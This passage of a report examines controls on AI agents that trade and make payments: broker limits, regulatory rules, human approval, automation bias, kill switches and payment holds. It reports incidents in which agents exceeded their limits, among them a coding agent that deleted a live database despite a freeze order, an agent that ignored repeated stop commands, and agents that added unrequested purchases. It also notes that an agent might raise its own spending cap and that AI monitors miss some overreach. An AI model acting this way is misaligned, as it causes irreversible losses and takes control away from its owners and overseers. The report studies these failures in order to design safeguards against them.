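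The scores describe what companies and developers have published, not how the systems behave when running. A broker may have limits it doesn't mention, and a customer may have turned off a limit that the broker describes. One person did the original scoring, language models helped with the rest, and no second person checked for agreement. A few scores could well be wrong, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that strong limits are rare. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent.

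### Three brokers' designs

Robinhood limits losses mainly by giving the agent a separate account and restricting the products it can trade. Wang and Saxena found no way for the agent to sell uncovered options or borrow. A customer who uses neither the optional cap on each trade nor the optional approval step can lose everything in the agent's account to a single mistake, but shouldn't lose more.

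tastytrade relies on checks on each order. Its software rejects any order that ties up more than $50,000 of the customer's buying power, unless the customer changes that figure. It also applies the account's own limits on quantity. By default, though, the software connects to real accounts, and it can reach every account that the customer's login details cover. If the account permits uncovered options, the agent can sell them.

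The $50,000 cap offers limited protection. It will rarely block a trade by a customer with $20,000. It also checks buying power, which measures what the broker sets aside for a trade rather than what the customer could lose, so an uncovered call can pass even though it has no maximum loss. Because customers run the software on their own computers, an agent that can edit files there might be able to raise the cap.

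Interactive Brokers has changed its design since Wang and Saxena scored it. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes the standard mode, in which the AI model drafts orders and the customer reviews and submits each one. On 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent trade without the customer approving each order.

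*AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes the limits Interactive Brokers places on a trading agent. The customer must first make at least 10 trades over two weeks in the mode where they approve every order. The agent then trades in a separate partition of the account, using only cash the customer has moved there. It can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows down its orders.

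| | Robinhood | tastytrade | Interactive Brokers (Autonomous Trading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | A dedicated account | Any account the login details cover | Cash in a separate partition |
| Limit on each order | Optional | $50,000 of buying power by default | None stated beyond the available cash |
| Approval of each order | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Uncovered options | Not allowed | Allowed if the account permits them | Not allowed, because there is no short selling or margin |

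Removing the human step has therefore probably reduced the worst possible loss at Interactive Brokers. In the standard mode, a customer can approve an uncovered call, which has no maximum loss, while an agent in the partition can lose only what the partition holds. The agent may still make mistakes more often, since nobody reviews its orders.

These limits apply only to agents that connect through the official route. Interactive Brokers warns that an agent that operates the customer's web browser has full control of the account, "without any controls or limits". The broker's systems probably can't easily distinguish such an agent from the customer.

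### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule that Knight Capital broke) applies to any broker that sends orders directly to an exchange. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must check that it:

- keeps the customer and the broker within credit or capital limits set in advance;
- has a reasonable price and size, both alone and together with other recent orders;
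- doesn't appear to be a duplicate;
- meets the legal requirements that apply before an order is placed, including any ban on that customer trading that security.

Brokers must generally keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control rather than leave them to a customer's agent. They must also review the controls every year and have their chief executive certify them.

The EU's RTS 6, a set of technical standards that has applied since 2018, specifies the types of limit that investment firms must use when they trade by algorithm. Firms must have price collars that work both on single orders and over a period of time, along with maximum order values and volumes. They must also limit the number of messages they send to an exchange, including changes and cancellations. An order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, so two simultaneous orders can't each pass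 a limit that they exceed together.

RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can run automatically. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system switches it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A similar limit would suit the agent that buys $100 of ROAR every minute when its owner expected one purchase a day.

Both sets of rules are meant mainly to protect brokers and markets, not to ensure that customers get what they wanted. If a customer has $50,000 in cash and the agent spends it all on shares in the wrong large company, the order would probably pass every check in either rulebook, because it is within the customer's credit limit, normally priced and too small to disturb the market. Wang and Saxena want brokers to apply tighter versions of these kinds of checks to agents, but they wouldn't detect that the agent had picked the wrong company.

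Limits also have to be low enough to stop the whole mistake. In May 2022, Citigroup's hard blocks rejected part of a trader's mistaken order and let the rest through. Lower limits block more correct orders, so RTS 6 lets a firm override a block, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the firm's risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

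## Does asking a person to approve large transactions work?

People asked to approve transactions catch some mistakes but let many through, including some of the largest on record. How many they catch seems to depend heavily on what the approval request shows them.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's mistaken share order of May 2022 is unusually well documented because two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order almost minute by minute. A person rather than an AI agent made the mistake, but an agent's owner would face similar warnings and confirmations.

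On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order system had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order was for about $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

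The trader then checked a field that normally shows the order's total value. The system calculated this by multiplying the number of units by the index's last closing price, but the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five reported hard blocks, and the rest were soft warnings. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, again because of the missing price. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override.

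The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. The trader then clicked OK on a final confirmation that showed the value of what was left, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The remaining orders went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries, and an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting it to show that the desk had a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices. It showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, which was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10.

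Citigroup lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

### Which controls held

| Control | Value of orders stopped |
|---|---|
| Trader's check of the total | None |
| Soft warnings | None |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | None |
| Rejections for closed markets or missing data | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion |
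| Two monitoring teams | None |

Software stopped about 94% of the mistaken order before anyone noticed it, although some of the suspended orders had already partly executed.

The hard blocks let so much through because they limited orders to $2 billion for each company's shares but did not cap the total. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total since 2013, at $4 billion by 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added a cap on the total there 11 days after the incident. A $4 billion cap still allows an order almost 70 times the size the trader intended, so it stops only the largest mistakes. Citigroup also cut the limit per company to $250 million.

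Another automatic control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about the orders and didn't pass them on. Its staff were busy phoning colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

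The trader's approval of the final confirmation is harder to explain because it showed the correct total. But the trader had just seen a field that seemed to confirm the order, and had probably clicked OK on many similar boxes before.

### When several people approve

Adding more approvers doesn't necessarily help. In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also repaid the principal with its own money, sending almost $900 million in total.

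Three people had approved the payment. The trial court found that the software would keep the loan repayment inside the bank only if staff filled in three fields, and all three approvers wrongly believed that one was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount.

Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court let those lenders keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022.

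If each approver independently missed one mistake in five, all three would miss only one in 125. But the Revlon approvers shared a false belief about the software, so the second and third added almost no protection.

Citigroup had a near miss in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025) reports that a payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, when they noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.

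That employee and the trader in 2022 both found the mistake by looking at its result in the bank's accounts or risk system, rather than by rereading the request. This suggests a second check works better when it uses different information from the first. But cases like these can't show how often a second approver helps, because a payment that someone stops in time rarely reaches a court or a newspaper.

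### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias matters for approvals because an agent that asks a person to approve a purchase is in effect recommending it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects of wrong AI suggestions on human judgment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

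Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and measured automation bias of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

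These percentages aren't directly comparable. The 7%, for example, is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right, while the mammogram figures cover only wrong suggestions. The studies with low rates also had people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. An agent's owner usually sees the finished order before forming their own judgment.

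People may be more careful with their own money than they are in experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence of bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the result.

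However, rejecting a purchase takes more effort than approving it. Approving a flight takes one tap, while someone who rejects it has to search again or explain the problem to the agent. The AI safety report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistake when the correction took extra work.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of approval prompts. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of attention, though, because most of what the agent proposes is fine and even careful users would accept it. If an agent makes one mistake in 200 bookings, a perfectly attentive owner should approve 99.5% of them, while an owner who never reads the requests would approve 100%.

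*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports involved both problems.

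These were mostly people comfortable with technical tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, errands and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

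Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved the insurance, a third approved the lounge pass, and 88% approved an unnecessary phone call to the airport. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some may have thought the insurance was a good idea, and no real money was at stake, so 40% isn't purely an error rate.

Asking participants to approve fewer actions didn't help. Some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They answered 11 approval requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For other participants, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and left the other ten for them to decide. Seven of those ten were unrequested, and participants still approved 46% of those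 seven.

So people didn't become more careful even when they should have refused most of the requests. The comparison with the rule-setters is less reliable, because Yan assigned some of them later rather than at random, and they saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Going from 18 requests to 10 or 11 is also a small change for someone used to hundreds.

People do seem to want a say over money. Of the 35 participants who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending.

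### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and interrupt the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on its coding agent let it run without approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

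Anthropic sees this as a sensible shift to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, says repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Each explanation could be true of some users, and the rise in interruptions suggests that at least some are still paying attention.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, often without information about the rest of the system.

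Fatigue probably carries over from coding to payments, because repetition causes it, whatever the subject. It should build up more slowly in shopping, where a household might approve a few purchases a week, than in trading, where an agent might propose dozens of orders a day.

Interrupting an agent works less well for financial transactions than for programming. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but a market order executes before anyone can react. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but nearly half of all actions were software work, and finance and online shopping each made up a few per cent at most. Irreversible actions would be far more common for an agent whose main job is to pay people.

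Timing is also a problem. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents carried out a task from start to finish and let the user check only the result. Checking at the end may be fine for a draft report, but it is too late if the agent has already bought a nonrefundable ticket.

### What an approval request should show

The most useful experiment on the design of requests comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file it has built from the raw invoices. Both the recipient and the file name look fine. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the requests:

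| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

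Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but only 20 people saw each version, so that difference could be due to chance. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly, which could be due to chance too. Because half the requests were bad, the volunteers may have been more alert than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

**Worst-case loss.** The most important consequence of a payment or trade is often the user's largest possible loss. If an agent leaves the protective put out of an options spread, the approval request could show "You could lose up to $9,900" instead of just naming the contract. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest this would help, but they didn't test dollar amounts, and it seems no other experiment has. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, which would be useful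 for nonrefundable fares but is also untested.

**Comparison with usual amounts.** Citigroup's final confirmation showed the correct total but nothing to compare it to. If it had also said that the order was thousands of times larger than usual for that desk, the trader would have been more likely to stop. The evidence for this is only indirect, since it comes from the trader noticing the mistake when a figure clashed with what they expected. To help a user spot a flight booked for the wrong weekend, the approval request could repeat the user's words next to the booking: "You asked for the second weekend in May. This flight leaves on the third."

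Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that people pay more attention when an agent asks less often. A stronger reason to limit requests is that people who get too many turn them off. Coding companies now use a separate AI model to decide which actions need attention. Anthropic's model blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of conversations in a similar mode are interrupted. Anthropic warns that its system doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

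**Approval requests should go through a channel the agent doesn't control.** If an agent confuses 200 shares with $200 and writes its own approval request, it will ask the owner to approve a $200 purchase, so the amount should come from the broker or bank that will execute the order. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their requests from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than from the agent's own account. Anthropic likewise hides the agent's explanations from its reviewing model, which did worse when it could read them along with the results of the agent's actions. The effect on human reviewers is still untested.

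The person's approval should also go through a separate channel, such as the bank's app on the owner's phone, so that the agent can't approve the transaction itself. A separate channel can still show a wrong figure, as Citigroup's software did when it replaced a missing price with −1. When a system can't calculate the amount, it should reject the order or show that the amount is unknown.

For the largest sums, a better method than adding a fourth approver would be for a second person to work out from the original instruction how much money should leave the bank, before seeing the first person's figure. The three people who approved the Revlon payment were confused about the software, but that confusion wouldn't have affected a sum worked out this way. A couple could do the same before an agent pays the deposit on a house. This idea rests on a few cases and common sense, not on experiments.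 A second AI agent would probably be a poor substitute for the second person, since Anthropic's shopkeeping agent shared many blind spots with the AI that supervised it.

### Is approval still worth having?

Asking a person to approve transactions is much better than not asking, even if they miss 40% of mistakes. Yan's participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of those the user hadn't requested and allowed 94% of those the user needed. If an owner blocked mistaken purchases at the same rate, their expected loss would fall by 60%, and reviewing each purchase would take only a few seconds.

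People can also catch mistakes that spending limits miss, but automatic blocks can be very effective where they apply. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43% to 5%. So for large transactions, it makes sense to use automatic blocks to limit the amount and ask the person about things only they know, such as the date, the destination and whether they want the item.

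Another argument for approval is that it assigns responsibility. Brokers that require approval of each order have a record that the customer agreed to it, and customers who know this may check more carefully. According to the AI safety report, automation bias seems to vary with accountability.

But responsibility doesn't always rest with the person who approved the transaction. The regulators fined Citigroup, not the trader, and, among other things, criticized its pop-up for letting people dismiss hundreds of warnings without reading them. It would be similarly unfair to blame a customer for approving an uncovered option if the request didn't include a warning that the loss could be unlimited.

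## How can a person stop an agent that is already acting?

Many agents now trade or pay without anyone approving each step, and more probably will. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes Sarah Breeden as doubting that people can realistically check every action an agent takes. When nobody checks in advance, the loss depends on how quickly someone can stop the agent and on what is left unfinished when it stops.

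### Noticing, deciding and acting

The time it takes to stop an agent has three parts:

time to a stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader took about 11 minutes to notice a mistaken order and three more to cancel it. At Knight Capital, much of the delay came from deciding what to do, as the software kept trading while engineers looked for the fault.

Alerts shorten the first part if they reach someone who can act on them. They should come from the broker's or bank's records, because an agent that has misread its instructions will report that everything is going well. For example, a broker could alert the owner that "Your agent has placed 20 orders in ten minutes", which the agent's own summary might leave out.

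Deciding whether to stop an agent takes time because people want to know what is wrong first. It's usually better to pause the agent and then investigate. Suppose a strange run of orders would cost $50 a minute if it were a malfunction, and finding out takes ten minutes. Letting the agent run for that long risks $500. If a pause costs $5 in missed trades, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a malfunction is above 1%.

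Acting is fastest when there is one control, the owner can reach it from a phone, and someone has tried it before.

All three parts have to be automatic if the agent is fast or the owner is asleep. An alert would not have helped the owner whose agent ordered cat litter every minute overnight. A rule that paused the agent after three identical orders would have left the owner with two spare bags and $10 in return fees, instead of about $2,400.

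### What 695 incidents show about failed stops

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which something went wrong between a person and an AI agent. Their definition of an agent was broad enough to include chatbots and smart speakers. In 453 incidents the user took part in each step (low autonomy), and in 242 the agent took the lead (high autonomy). They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. Four kinds concern stopping an agent or undoing what it did:

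| Failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly remedy the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

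Lack of time to intervene was a factor in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. Part of this gap comes from how the groups are defined, since a user who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. Attempts to stop the agent failed in 7% of the high-autonomy incidents and 6% of the others.

Some of the 54 agents acted too fast for a person to stop them. A coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Others had no checkpoint where they had to wait for a person. Someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Wang and colleagues give no separate counts for these two causes, so it's unclear how many of the incidents an approval step might have prevented.

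In one failed stop, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails in bulk and sent repeated stop commands from a phone, but they had no effect. By the time the director reached a computer and shut down the program, the agent had permanently deleted over 200 emails. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recover the money already spent on technicians who were on the road.

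These figures can't show how often agents fail, because most failures never reach a journalist or an incident database. The search also missed some reported failures. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed around 230 in total. The high-autonomy group includes both agents whose users approved a plan beforehand and agents whose users saw only the result, so the figures can't show how much approval helps.

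Most of these incidents involve files, software or conversations, not payments. The nine-second deletion is still a fair comparison for trading, where a market order can execute in less than a second. A person could not stop such an order but could stop the ones after it.

### Why the stop has to bypass the model

A stop command typed into a chat is just more text for the language model to process. The model may not process it until the current step ends, which could take minutes with some of the trading agents in the FARSIGHT project. It may also fail to follow the command. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database even though the owner had told it to freeze all changes.

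A reliable stop, like a reliable spending limit, therefore works on the software that carries out the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for example by shutting down the program or asking an administrator. In one case neighbours called the police to unplug a smart speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m.

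The safest place for the stop control is with the broker or bank. An owner can close the agent's program on a laptop, but a second copy may still be running elsewhere with the same login. A block at the broker stops both copies and works even if the laptop has frozen.

EU rules give trading firms a similar backup. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself for technical reasons.

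### From pausing an agent to halting a market

The mildest override is to pause new transactions. The agent can still read prices and suggest trades, but the software rejects anything it tries to send. A pause is easy to reverse, so it suits cases where the owner only suspects a problem. It doesn't affect orders the agent has already sent, such as an offer to buy shares below the current price.

A kill switch halts the agent and cancels its outstanding orders, either all of them or only some. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page from a maker of trading software, describes a screen that can cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit this to buys or sells. The user must confirm before the orders are cancelled, which takes a few seconds but helps prevent someone from cancelling the wrong account's orders.

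The next step up is revoking the agent's credentials, such as its login or payment token. This works even when the agent's own software is faulty or under someone else's control. However, orders already at the exchange usually stay there, and a shop can still collect a payment that the card issuer has approved. Revoking the login too early can also remove the means of cancelling those orders. If there is time, it's better to pause the agent, then cancel its orders, and then revoke its credentials.

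Freezing the whole account blocks every route to the money, including any the owner has forgotten about. It also locks out the owner, who may need to sell a risky position or pay the rent. Giving the agent its own account makes a freeze much less disruptive.

Only an exchange or a regulator can halt a market. US exchanges pause trading in a single share for at least five minutes once its price has stayed at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds. They also stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. If the index falls 20%, the exchanges end trading for the day.

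Even a very short pause can help. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic system stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, perhaps because buyers had time to return. But many individual shares kept falling for some minutes.

Market pauses rarely help the owner of a faulty agent, because they respond to prices and the agent's orders are usually too small to trigger one. In the FARSIGHT simulation, even hundreds of agents selling at once after the false headline didn't trigger a pause.

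### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not undo the trades and payments it has already made. If the owner cancels an order for 1,000 shares, the agent may already have bought 600, and the rest may still fill before the exchange processes the cancellation. A bank transfer may also have left the owner's account but not yet reached the recipient when the agent is stopped.

Stopping an agent between two related steps can increase the harm. If the owner stops an agent after it has sold the first put in the earlier bull put spread but before it has bought the protective put, the possible loss is $9,900 instead of $400. A kill switch for an options agent therefore needs a rule for unfinished spreads.

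The owner first needs an accurate list of open positions, pending orders and payments in transit. This list should come from the broker and the bank, because the agent's record may be missing the last few transactions, especially if the software crashed. If the owner restarts the agent without correcting its record, the agent may send those transactions again.

### Halting, handing over or closing positions

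The owner can then leave the positions alone, hand them to someone else or close them. Leaving them alone costs nothing immediately, but their value can still change.

Handing over makes sense when the positions need attention and another person knows how to manage them. That person needs the list of positions and the owner's original instructions, or they may undo a trade the owner wanted. They also need to be paying attention. Wang and colleagues list a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On the last trip, the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite repeated warnings. An owner whose agent has traded well for months may be just as unprepared to take over.

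Closing positions immediately can cost more than waiting. Suppose an owner discovers at 8 p.m. that an agent has bought $50,000 of shares in the wrong small company. Few people trade in the evening, and the highest bid is 4% below the last daytime price, so selling immediately would cost $2,000. Selling the next morning, when trading is busier, might cost 0.5%, or $250.

Waiting until morning saves $1,750 on average if the price is as likely to rise overnight as to fall. Bad news overnight could make waiting the worse choice, but only if the price fell by more than 3.5%. That would happen about one night in 25 if overnight price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2%. An owner who couldn't afford that loss might still sell part of the holding in the evening.

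When the possible loss is very large, paying a poor price to get out may well be worthwhile. If the agent has sold an uncovered call, for example, the owner could lose far more than $2,000 overnight. For the unfinished spread, the owner could instead buy the missing put, which restores the protection without closing the trade. Closing a position of a few hundred dollars in a heavily traded share costs so little during market hours that the owner may as well do it immediately.

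The FARSIGHT simulation showed that an automatic rule to sell everything is dangerous when many agents hold the same share. A kill switch should therefore halt trading by default and leave the decision to sell to a person, except for positions whose losses could exceed the money in the account.

### What EU rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers each part of stopping time for investment firms that trade by algorithm.

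It requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time whenever the algorithms are sending orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch, so that someone else can respond if the trader misses a problem or hesitates. Firms must also be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time.

To speed up the decision, firms need a written policy on when to use the kill switch. Compliance staff must always be able to contact someone with access to it. Firms also have to test their emergency contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours.

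The kill switch must be able to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange the firm uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Otherwise it might have to cancel thousands of good orders to remove a few bad ones. Every year, firms must check that their controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months. This test is sensible because a malfunctioning algorithm may flood the system with messages just when staff need the switch.

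RTS 6 also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain after the shutdown.

These duties don't apply to a private customer with a trading agent. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange must be able to cut off their orders, but most private customers trade through an ordinary broker account and depend on whatever stop button the broker offers.

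### What supervisors have found

Recent reviews suggest that trading firms have most of the required controls but don't always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. At some firms, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand how those controls worked. Some lists of algorithms also omitted the people approved to operate them. Gaps like these could delay the response to an emergency, when staff need to know whom to call.

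In its reply to an information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA says it asked two of the ten firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they will make specific improvements. This suggests that only a minority of the firms had serious problems.

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, began its own review in 2024, prompted by the fall in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's mistaken order caused in 2022. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) concludes that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that the way they ran them was "not always robust".

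The briefing isn't binding, but two of its recommendations would suit AI agents well. A firm that uses another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent or help. Similarly, a broker or owner should be able to suspend an agent without waiting for the AI company. ESMA also describes a range of responses to an alert, from stopping one algorithm in one share or market to using the kill switch. Wang and colleagues found that users of AI agents often lack these intermediate options and can only let the agent continue or turn it off.

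ESMA's review focused on pre-trade controls. The FCA's review also covered governance, testing and market abuse surveillance, but the FCA published no separate finding on kill switches. Neither regulator reported how long firms take to stop a faulty algorithm. There is therefore much better evidence that firms have suitable controls than that they can use them quickly.

### Deliberate delay

Delaying a transaction also gives people time to step in. For example, since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than normal if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and need time to investigate. The rule has no minimum amount.

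Singapore's rules on phishing scams set thresholds instead. Since 2025, banks there have had to watch for accounts with at least S$50,000 that lose more than half their balance within 24 hours. If a bank detects this, it must block the payment until the customer confirms it, or hold it for at least 24 hours.

In an account with S$60,000, a single payment of S$35,000 would cross the threshold, as would ten payments of S$3,500 in one day. The threshold depends on the account's balance, so a S$35,000 payment from an account with S$1 million wouldn't trigger a hold. But someone with S$40,000 could lose all of it without reaching the threshold, even though that loss might hurt them more.

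Neither country designed its holds to catch agents' mistakes. A payment to a genuine hotel for the wrong weekend gives a UK bank no reason to suspect fraud and would rarely take half of someone's savings.

A clearance period would extend the idea to agents. The owner would receive a notice of the agent's payment, which would go through after a set time unless the owner cancelled it. The wait could depend on the amount, with no delay below $500, an hour from $500 to $5,000, and a day above that. Unlike an approval request, a clearance period would let a wanted payment go through even if the owner was too busy to respond.

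How well this works depends on whether the owner sees the notice in time. If someone checks their phone at random moments, every two hours on average, the chance that they look during a wait of *w* hours is

1 − e^(−*w*/2)

This is about 39% for a one-hour wait, 63% for two hours and 95% for six. If the owner recognises only 60% of mistakes, as in Yan's experiment on approvals, they would catch about 57% of them with a six-hour wait. A much longer wait would hardly help, because the owner would still fail to recognise the other 40%.

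A delay helps only if someone sees the notice. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent and queued instructions to move its funds. Nobody saw the instructions until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. A queue that alerted the owner to every large transfer might have saved the money.

The harm a delay does depends on the transaction. Waiting a day to send the deposit on a house is usually harmless if the buyer plans for it, but a cheap flight may sell out within the hour. A share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by about 0.3% in ten minutes, or roughly $30 on a $10,000 order. The move is about as likely to help the owner as to hurt them, so the average cost to a long-term investor is close to zero. But an agent that trades on price differences lasting a few seconds would miss them if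 it had to wait ten minutes.

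## How does a travel-booking agent recover from a mistake?

Most travel bookings leave more time to fix a mistake than a share order does, but the cost of fixing it rises in jumps. An agent that notices a wrong date before it pays can correct it for free, but once the plane has left, the same mistake can cost more than the whole trip.

### A family trip with one wrong date

Suppose a family of four in Chicago asks an agent in March to book a week in San Diego, from Saturday 12 June to Saturday 19 June 2027. The flights cost $400 per person each way, or $3,200 altogether, and the hotel costs $400 a night, or $2,800. The total is $6,000.

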